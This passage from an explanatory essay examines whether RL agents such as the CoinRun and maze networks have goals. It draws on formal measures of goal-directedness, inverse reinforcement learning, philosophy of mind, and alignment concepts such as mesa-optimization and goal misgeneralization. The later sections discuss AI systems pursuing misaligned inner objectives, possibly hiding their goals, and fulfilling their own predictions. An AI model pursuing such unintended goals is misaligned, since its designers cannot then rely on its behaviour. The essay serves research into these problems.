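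The researchers tested the measure only in CliffWorld, a 4×10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. Scores fell toward zero as they made the policy more random. When they widened the goal region from one square to four, an optimal policy's score against the true reward fell, because more policies do well on an easier task. Its score against the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so its behaviour fit the narrower goal of reaching only those. An agent that always runs to the end of a level would likewise score higher against "the last column" than against "somewhere in the right half", whichever of the two it had been trained to reach.

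Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if a difference in one early move takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise treating a score as a measure of how much evidence of goal-directedness particular variables provide. A low score may only mean that the experimenter measured the wrong variables.

### Successors, and the nearest thing to an application

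Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that takes less computation. They measure how much more likely a policy is to have come from one sampling method than from another. The first method draws a random reward function and finds a near-optimal policy for it, and the second draws a policy at random. They train a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If it gives a policy an 80 percent chance of coming from the first method, the policy's goal-directedness is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

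In small random environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed put, which optimised policies did less often. Xu and Rivera also tried the approach on simple games and on a fine-tuned language model. The ratio indicates whether a policy looks optimised for some reward but does not identify the reward, so it would not show whether a CoinRun agent was pursuing the coin or the right end of the level.

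Later work has mostly moved to language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a task with what its measured capabilities would allow. A score of 0 means random performance and 1 means full use of the capabilities. In the CoinRun rerun by Armstrong and colleagues, the standard agent's surplus of coins was about a fifth of the retrained agent's, which is a rough analogue of such a score. The analogy is only rough because the retrained agent is a different network and may have achieved more than the standard agent could.

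*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a newer formal definition of goal misgeneralization. The agent must be robustly capable in the new conditions, as measured by a wrong goal, but the definition does not distinguish agents with goals from devices. An agent that runs right and clears every pit would probably meet it even if its behaviour were only a reflex. The paper also proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals, as with *R*_coin and *R*_end, may produce goal misgeneralization.

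Nobody appears to have computed the agents-and-devices test or MEG for a trained CoinRun or Maze agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* comes closest, using a corner reward to check that its failing mice could still navigate. That check is much more limited than the formal tests, because it compares only two rewards chosen beforehand and doesn't consider devices as an alternative. But it uses real trained networks and only requires running them and adding up a different reward.

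### Rewards that no single level can tell apart

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and researchers in the field have long known that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of this problem. The first, representational unidentifiability, is mostly harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each does not change the best policy. A constant reward fits any behaviour, so no experiment can rule it out.

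The second source, experimental unidentifiability, arises when two rewards both make the observed behaviour optimal but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. In their example, a walker on a grid always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also get a small reward at a square *y* that lies on some of the shortest paths. Moving the walls shows that *y* matters. In another maze, the walker prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4 steps away. If it discounts rewards by 0.8 per step, the rate in their simulations, *y* must be worth at least 0.8^7, or about 21 percent, of *x*.

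An experimenter who can decide where every action leads can remove this kind of ambiguity. Amin and Singh show that the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The first environments offer choices between pairs of states, and each one halves the candidates for the best and the worst state. Later environments offer a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. About 20 environments would be enough for 100 states and a precision of one percent.

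An experimenter who can only build walls can infer less about an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh simulated 10×10 grids in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Observing the agent in a single maze left the estimated reward for at least one square off by more than 5, even in the best of the many configurations they tried.

All of this assumes that the agent behaves optimally, which is hard to maintain for the maze networks. With their discount of 0.999 per step, seven extra steps reduce a prize's value by only 0.7 percent. If a mouse that gave up cheese because it was a few steps too far were planning optimally, it would have to value the cheese and the corner almost equally in every maze where that happened. It seems more plausible that the mouse was not planning optimally.

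### Imperfect agents

Once an agent may make mistakes, the ambiguity gets worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a policy into two parts: a reward function, and a planner that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the agent's skills and errors. An observer sees only the result. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, so the policy by itself rules out no reward at all. Applied to a network that runs past coins, several pairs give exactly the same moves:

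| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Being as far right as possible | A skilled one |
| Being as far left as possible | One that always does the opposite of what would help |
| Nothing | One that produces these moves for any reward |
| Each move that the network makes | One that takes the best immediate reward |
| Coins | A skilled one that overlooks coins away from the end wall |

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair, and show that this does not help. Any pair determines the policy, and a few short operations turn the policy into the pairs in the third and fourth rows. Those degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest in any reasonable programming language. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few more symbols, so the pairs in the first two rows are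 about equally simple.

They also claim that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue for this qualitatively and state it as a conjecture about humans, whose biases take a great deal of detail to describe. The conjecture carries over fairly well to the last row of the table, because anyone who says that the network wants coins but overlooks some of them has to specify which ones.

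They propose adding assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply. Both formal measures contain such assumptions. The agents-and-devices test allows a goal-directed walker to err at random with probability ε, and MEG allows more frequent errors when little is at stake. Neither allows for a systematic error, such as failing to detect coins on ledges, so both would classify a coin-seeker with that defect as an agent that does not care about coins. The reversed pair also appears in MEG, which gives a utility function and its negative the same score.

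### What more levels can settle

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the strong assumptions under which behavioural experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal. The agent must observe everything, maximise its utility optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be able to design those environments. The researchers thought these assumptions unlikely to hold for language models, and looked for signs of goals inside the network instead.

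The game-playing agents come only somewhat closer to meeting the requirements. Experimenters can design the levels almost freely, but the CoinRun agent, unlike the mouse, doesn't see its whole level, and neither agent plays optimally. Perfect generalisation is the hardest requirement, because a relocation test is meant to find out how the agent generalises. When an agent behaves oddly in a new kind of level, the cause may be its goal or its reaction to an unfamiliar picture, and testing it on another new level raises the same question.

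Within those limits, testing on more levels can still rule out combinations of goal and skill. The passable wall is evidence against the hypothesis that the agent seeks the wall and can stop there, but the agent may still seek the wall and fail to recognise it in time. Repeating a test with small changes in the scenery can make such explanations less plausible, since each one has to cover more cases.

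Testing an agent in more levels cannot distinguish some pairs of explanations for its behaviour. An experimenter could build a short piece of tall wall beside a coin in the middle of a level, then try the coin alone and the wall alone. If the agent turned aside only for the two together, it might recognise coins only next to walls, or it might recognise every coin but want only those next to walls. Either agent would make the same moves in every possible level.

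## Whether a steady tendency amounts to a goal

Philosophers disagree about whether two agents that always make the same moves can have different goals. For example, one agent might see coins only when they are beside walls, while another sees every coin but wants only the ones beside walls. Some philosophers hold that behaviour settles what an agent wants. Others think it depends on what happens inside the agent, or on how the agent came to behave as it does. The CoinRun agent that runs right and the 5×5 maze network are useful for comparing these views, because researchers have described both as pursuing goals and the description doesn't quite fit either.

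### The program that brought its queen out early

Daniel Dennett told a story about a chess programmer who criticised a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Dennett found the remark useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program represented the idea that the queen should come out early. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) quotes the passage and asks what such a description attributes to a program.

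Dennett's own answer is the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires, works out what it ought to do given those, and predicts that it will do that. The observer can allow for particular failings, such as a chess program valuing rooks no more than knights. If the predictions are reliably good, Dennett sees no further question about whether the system really has the beliefs and desires. When two descriptions predict equally well, there may be no fact about which is right, and he would say the same of the two coin-seekers above.

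Assuming that the agent has a goal adds little in CoinRun. "It wants to get to the right" predicts the agent's moves, but so does "it presses right and jumps over things", which is just as short. The two descriptions predict different moves only in levels nobody has tried, such as one where the agent must first go back to the left to move forward. The assumption is more useful for the maze network, because no short rule about buttons gets a mouse through a new maze, and the mechanical alternative is a calculation with 3.5 million parameters. An observer can predict most of the mouse's choices by assuming that it wants cheese, especially near the top-right corner, and otherwise wants to go up and right.

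Cummins agrees that such descriptions are common and useful, but he objects that Dennett does not ask how they relate to what the system represents. The same early queen moves could come from very different programs.

In one, which Cummins finds dull, the program builds the goal "deploy the highest-rated piece" while it runs, and early in a game that piece is the queen. The goal then exists inside the system even though nobody wrote it into the program. He sets this case aside and looks for programs that bring the queen out without ever forming such a goal:

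- The program considers its lowest-rated pieces first and goes on to higher ones only if it finds no acceptable move. Its test of a good move rewards aggression, which suits the later game. Few opening moves are aggressive enough, so it reaches the queen too soon.
- The program uses poor tactics to control the centre. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Here, Cummins says, the goal is really the opponent's.
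- The program contains the instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. It carries out the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it.

Ordinary games might not distinguish these programs, but the second would keep its queen at home against an opponent who never threatened its knights. Changing the weight on aggression would alter the first program's openings but not the third's. A defender of Dennett can reply that these are also facts about behaviour, and that an observer who saw enough games would replace "it wants its queen out" with "it wants to protect its knights". That is fair, but it means the original description was a summary of the games so far.

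"The CoinRun agent heads for the end of the level" may be a summary of the same kind. Cummins compares his second chess program to directions to his house that consist only of turns and landmarks. The directions lead there, but nobody could tell from them where he lives without following them on the ground or on a sufficiently detailed map. Pressing right and jumping leads to the end of a CoinRun level because the game's designers put the end on the right. If the agent failed to cross a mirrored level, that would show that the levels, not the agent, had supplied the destination.

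Another of Cummins's examples fits the critic. A program for finding faults in circuits checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it starts on the capacitors, it therefore has the information that the power is fine, even if it hasn't stored that fact anywhere. In CoinRun, the end wall normally comes into view only if the character has survived the hazards before it. A network that responds to the wall with a high estimate has, in the same sense, the information that the danger is over, without needing an internal state that stands for safety.

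### Desire as a pattern of tendencies

On a dispositional account, wanting an outcome means being disposed to do whatever would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Unlike on Dennett's view, this tendency is a real feature of the agent whether or not an observer finds it useful to mention. Wanting also requires more than repeating a single movement. For example, someone who wants to get home will take the bus if the train is late.

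One objection to treating steady tendencies as desires is that too many things would have them. Rubber bands have a steady tendency to stretch, and stones to fall. The usual reply is to also require flexibility, meaning that the system reaches the same result by different means from different starting points. A stone that lands on a ledge stays there, so it lacks this flexibility.

By that standard, the maze network does fairly well. It reaches nearby cheese from squares it would never normally visit, and it leaves the route to the corner to do so. Its tendency toward cheese weakens when the cheese is far from the corner, but the strength of a desire can depend on circumstances, just as people want ice cream more on hot days.

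The CoinRun agent is harder to classify. It varies its means to some extent, running on flat ground, jumping over pits, and waiting or dodging when an enemy is in the way, all of which keep it moving right. However, no published test has required it to move left to get further right later. It may therefore be disposed to get to the right, or only to keep pushing right. In the second case, a dispositional account would attribute no desire to be anywhere.

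The phrase "if one's beliefs were true" lets an observer explain away almost any failure by adding a false belief, which brings back the ambiguity between rewards and planners. For example, one could say that the CoinRun agent wants coins but wrongly believes that they exist only beside end walls. Defenders of the account generally reply that an observer has to assign beliefs and desires together, to fit the whole pattern of behaviour. That requirement rules out some false beliefs but not this one, because it is exactly the belief that training on ordinary levels would produce.

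### A state that stands for the outcome

Cummins draws a sharper line between having a tendency and representing something. In his example, two people repair an appliance that won't start. The novice has the goal of starting it and believes that an unplugged appliance won't start, so he works out that the plug needs checking. The expert just checks the plug. Both do the same thing, but the novice is slower, makes different mistakes, and can use the belief about plugs to reach other conclusions. For Cummins, a system that carries out a rule doesn't thereby know or believe anything, because knowing and believing require a representation that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and revise in light of evidence.

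On the corresponding account of goals, only explicit goals count, meaning inner states that represent an outcome and guide the choice of means. The CoinRun agent probably has no such state. Like Cummins's expert, it has a learned response to each kind of scene, and nobody has found a state in it that represents the end of the level. Trinh and colleagues' evidence suggests that it does not represent the coin either.

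Changing the network's weights would remove the rule "go right", but that does not show that the network has access to the rule. Cummins makes the same point about chess. The file that contains a chess program represents the program's rules to the interpreter, the separate software that reads and runs the file, but the chess system has no access to them. Similarly, the computer reads the weights to calculate the network's output, but nothing in the network's own calculation can access them as information about what to do.

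For the maze network, Mini and colleagues claim to have found goal representations that are "redundant, distributed, and retargetable", and believe they were the first to locate any in a trained policy network. The eleven channels satisfy half of the definition, because they represent the cheese's location and later layers use them. It is less clear whether they represent the cheese as an outcome to bring about, since they could equally be the mouse's belief about where the cheese is.

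The design of the network makes the second possibility more likely. Mini and colleagues point out in their forum post that its convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring positions, and that no layer connects the whole picture until the end. Halfway through the network, where the team found the channels, an activation can reflect only the part of the maze around it. It can reflect nearby cheese, but not whether a mouse starting from a distant square has chosen that cheese over the corner. If the network contains a state that represents the selected target, that state has to be in a later layer.

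A commenter on the post suggested looking for planning by subtracting the cheese vector at each layer in turn. While the network is still decoding the picture, the subtraction should hide the cheese, and the layer where this stops working should be the one where planning starts. The experiment is sensible, but a failure would be ambiguous. Later layers combine the positions of the cheese and the mouse, and the vector is computed with the mouse at the start of the maze. The subtraction could therefore stop working after the mouse has taken a few steps, even in a network that never plans.

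Cummins himself raises a difficulty for the representational account. A representation affects a system's behaviour only through the rules the system executes, and the system doesn't represent those rules. Every explicit goal therefore depends on a bare tendency to act on it, so it may seem arbitrary to accept such a tendency there but not in the CoinRun agent. The best reply is that separate habits would need separate edits, whereas if one state stands for the target, a single edit to it should redirect the agent in every kind of level, including ones that call for moves the agent has never combined before.

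### Goals that come from learning

Some philosophers look at an agent's history rather than its present state. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) starts from Fred Dretske's view that behaviour counts as action only if the system learned it in a certain way. Some internal state has to correlate with a feature of the environment, and the system has to learn to produce the behaviour in that state partly because of the correlation. For example, a bird that finds red pellets tasty comes to peck when its visual system signals red pellets.

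In CoinRun, dodging a buzzsaw meets Dretske's conditions, at least in the earlier network that Hilton's team studied, where weakening the buzzsaw detector made buzzsaws kill the agent far more often. Running right may not meet them. If the network presses right in any scene without an obstacle, its running does not depend on any state that correlates with a feature of the level. The maze network's turns toward cheese easily meet the conditions.

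Butlin thinks these conditions are too weak. AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, develops an internal pattern that correlates with pandas and learns to answer "panda" because of it, but it doesn't pursue anything. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, which means it strengthens an output because of what the output makes possible later. AlexNet's answer to one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. In CoinRun, a jump over a pit earns no reward by itself, but it changes what the agent sees next, and the training algorithm reinforces it because it leads toward a coin.

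Both game-playing networks pass this test. Their training algorithm uses the critic to assign credit for a reward to earlier moves, with nearly the same formula as Q-learning, Butlin's main example. The agent does not need an inner model of the game, since Butlin accepts methods that only record how much reward tended to follow each move. Relocation tests switch learning off, but the frozen network's moves still result from the kind of learning the test requires.

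For Butlin, an agent's actions are outputs that learning selected for their contribution to greater reward, and they succeed or fail by that standard. On this view, an agent that runs past a coin and jumps against the wall until time runs out is failing at its own goal and has not acquired a different one. The term "goal misgeneralization" suggests nearly the opposite.

The reward functions *R*_coin and *R*_end are a problem for this verdict because they give the same rewards in training and so would produce identical networks. If the goal is simply "more reward", the two networks share a goal, but whether missing a coin is a failure still depends on which reward function the game applies. If the goal is whatever earned the reward in training, one network aims for the coin and the other, though identical, aims for the last column.

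Butlin would probably accept the second option, because he accepts similar results elsewhere. On his view, a network trained by supervised learning to copy every move of a reinforcement learner would not be an agent, even though nobody could tell the two apart by their play. He also thinks a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. He compares this to biology, where many philosophers hold that an organ's function depends on what its predecessors were selected for doing.

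Butlin means his account to separate agents from things like hearts and image classifiers. He does not offer it as an account of having a goal in mind, or of the psychologists' contrast between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. Psychologists test for that contrast by making a reward less valuable. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food, they let it eat its fill and see whether it still presses. A rat that stops was pressing for the food, and one that carries on was pressing from habit. Nobody can run quite this test on the frozen networks, which have no memory or appetite. The picture would have to show that the cheese had lost its value, and the network would have to have learned what that sign meant.

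### Stricter and looser tests of agency

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, allows reinforcement learners a minimal form of agency but reserves "action for reasons" for those that use a model of their environment to search forward through possible futures. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) places a similar requirement on agency as such. Under its functional definition, an agent must be able to make counterfactual models of what would happen if it did one thing or another.

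The CoinRun agent almost certainly falls short of this. Its training algorithm involves no forward search, and its critic gives a single estimate for the current picture without predicting what would follow each button press. The maze network might have learned something more. Its moves depend on walls a long way off, which could mean that it compares where different corridors lead. But a network could solve a maze without loops with less computation by filling in every dead end, one square at a time, until only the route to the target remains. Convolutional layers are well suited to this kind of local, repeated operation. A network that used this method would take the right turn without representing what would happen if it took the wrong one.

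A defender of Butlin's minimal account could argue that these stricter tests focus on the wrong thing. Neither AlexNet nor a typical game-playing network does much reasoning when it produces an output, yet Butlin thinks they produce their outputs for very different reasons, which can be seen only by looking at their training.

Some theories of desire also involve reward. *Reinforcement learning* (2022), a guide for philosophers of mind, argues that ideas from the field can shape the debate about what desire is. On the simplest reward-based theory, to desire something is to treat it as a reward, so that getting it drives learning. This gives three answers for the CoinRun agent, depending on what counts as the reward. In training, the game gave reward for coins, which suggests that the agent wanted coins. In the relocation test, nothing drives learning, which suggests that the agent wants nothing.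 If desire instead follows the learned estimate of future reward, the critic's high values near the end wall suggest that the agent wants to be there, although it runs straight through the wall when it can. A theory designed for animals, whose reward system is part of them and keeps working, is hard to apply to a network whose reward came from outside and then stopped.

### Behavioural and inner objectives

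Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have had a similar dispute. Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced mesa-optimization in 2019, count a system as an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer by this definition, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-objective" for the objective that a learned optimizer uses in its search, and distinguish it from the behavioural objective.

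By these definitions, the CoinRun agent has a behavioural objective of moving right and no known mesa-objective. The maze network's behavioural objective is harder to state, and no one has found search in that network either. In familiar levels, a network with enough good habits could do everything that a searching one does, so one could object that the definition excludes too much. But Hubinger and colleagues care about search because a system that can look for new ways to reach its objective may find some that its training never covered.

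Langosco and colleagues kept their experiments out of this dispute. They note that mesa-optimization can be a concern even without goal misgeneralization, because a mesa-optimizer might pursue the correct objective by undesirable means. For example, a prediction system might make its own forecasts come true. They also concede that under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization, goal misgeneralization may be the same thing as having a misaligned mesa-optimizer. They chose a separate name partly to avoid relying on any notion of optimization. But they explain in a footnote that by "goal" they mean goal-directed, or optimizing, behaviour, so their definition still includes optimization as a pattern that an observer sees.

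### Many goals or none

Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope helped to develop, does not assume that an agent has a single objective. In the discussion under the maze team's forum post, a member of the team said the theory claims that agents will have multiple goals that depend on context, that the situations in which an agent earned reward in the past predict which goal will be active, and that each goal consists of smaller circuits, or subshards, that an experimenter can influence separately. On this view, the maze network has a cheese shard and some kind of top-right shard, and the channels that track the cheese are part of the cheese shard. Shard theorists could describe the CoinRun agent as having one dominant influence toward the right and smaller ones that make it jump and dodge.

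A comment under the post used the maze network to argue against the view that training selects for reward first, and that inductive bias only decides between goals that earn the maximum. When the cheese is always in the extreme corner, going to the corner earns full reward, so on this view training could produce a corner-seeker. But when the cheese can be anywhere in a 5×5 region, going to the corner often misses it. On this view, training should then have produced a mouse that always seeks cheese, but it did not.

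This argument works against the view that training selects one simple goal from a list, but it is weaker against the view that training selects whole policies. A policy of heading for the corner and turning aside for nearby cheese earned almost full reward in training, so inductive bias could have favoured it over plain cheese-seeking as a tie-breaker, as usual. A second commenter doubted that anyone held the criticised view, because it implies that training would nearly always select a network that memorised its training data.

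Shard theory is hard to assess because "goal" in its first claim can be read in two ways. If a shard is any learned response that a situation triggers, the theory is difficult to refute but uninformative, since almost every network has such responses. If a shard is a goal in the stronger sense, with a target that it pursues by whatever means the maze allows, each shard should show the flexibility that the dispositional account requires. The pull toward cheese shows this flexibility over short distances. The evidence for the top-right shard is weaker, because the mouse often settles on the right-hand side well short of the corner.

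In a 2024 essay on whether trained AI systems are likely to hide their goals, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected the idea that a network's goal is a separate component that the rest of the network uses. They argued that training is unlikely to build such a component, because it adjusts all the weights together for good behaviour. On their view, to talk about a network's goals is to describe its behaviour. A full description of how the CoinRun agent acts in every sort of level would therefore leave no further question of whether it *really* wants to be on the right.

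The most direct challenge to this argument is that some systems do have a distinct goal component. A conventional chess program evaluates positions separately from searching for moves, so a programmer can replace either part without changing the other. Learned networks may sometimes come close to this. The Heist study found information about the current target in earlier layers than information about how to reach it, and one edit made the agent pursue a different key. Belrose and Pope could answer that this separation is only partial, and that the network needed it because its target changed several times in each level. The CoinRun agent had one destination, so it had nothing to keep separate. On that reading, whether a network has a distinct goal component depends on what its training required, and someone would have to check each network individually.

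### Which disagreements a test could settle

Much of the argument between these accounts turns on facts that nobody has yet established. The rest concerns how to use a word.

| Question | Who gives different answers | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Will the CoinRun agent go left in order to get further right? | Those who see a reflex, and those who see a disposition to get right | A level where the way forward starts to the left |
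| Does one part of the maze network hold the selected target? | Those who expect an explicit goal, and shard theorists | An edit in a late layer that redirects the mouse in every kind of maze |
| Does the maze network consider where its moves lead? | Those who require search or counterfactual models, and those who suspect dead-end filling | Finding states that stand for the results of moves it does not make, and erasing them |
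| Would a network that copied the agent's moves have its goals? | Butlin, and Dennett | No test of the networks |
| Is a pull toward cheese that fades far from the corner a goal? | Almost everyone | Mostly a choice of words |

The last two rows differ because Dennett and Butlin are asking different things. They could agree on every weight and every move of the copying network and still disagree about whether it has goals. Butlin wants a standard by which an output can be a mistake, which a history of learning can supply, while Dennett wants a description that predicts what the network will do. Someone who has the copy's weights doesn't need its history to predict its next move.

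A shard theorist calls the mouse's fading pull toward cheese a context-dependent goal, while someone who reserves "goal" for an outcome that an agent values wherever it is would call it a habit, or several. The disagreement is mostly verbal, because both expect the mouse to go out of its way for cheese near the corner and ignore similar cheese elsewhere.

The choice of word still affects what people expect in cases that nobody has tried. Someone who hears that the CoinRun agent has the goal of getting to the right will tend to assume that it would turn back, climb or wait if that were the only way to get there, while someone who hears that it has a habit of running right will not. If two people both say "goal" but only one expects the agent to turn back, they have a real disagreement about the case in the first row of the table, and a level that would settle it would be easy to build.
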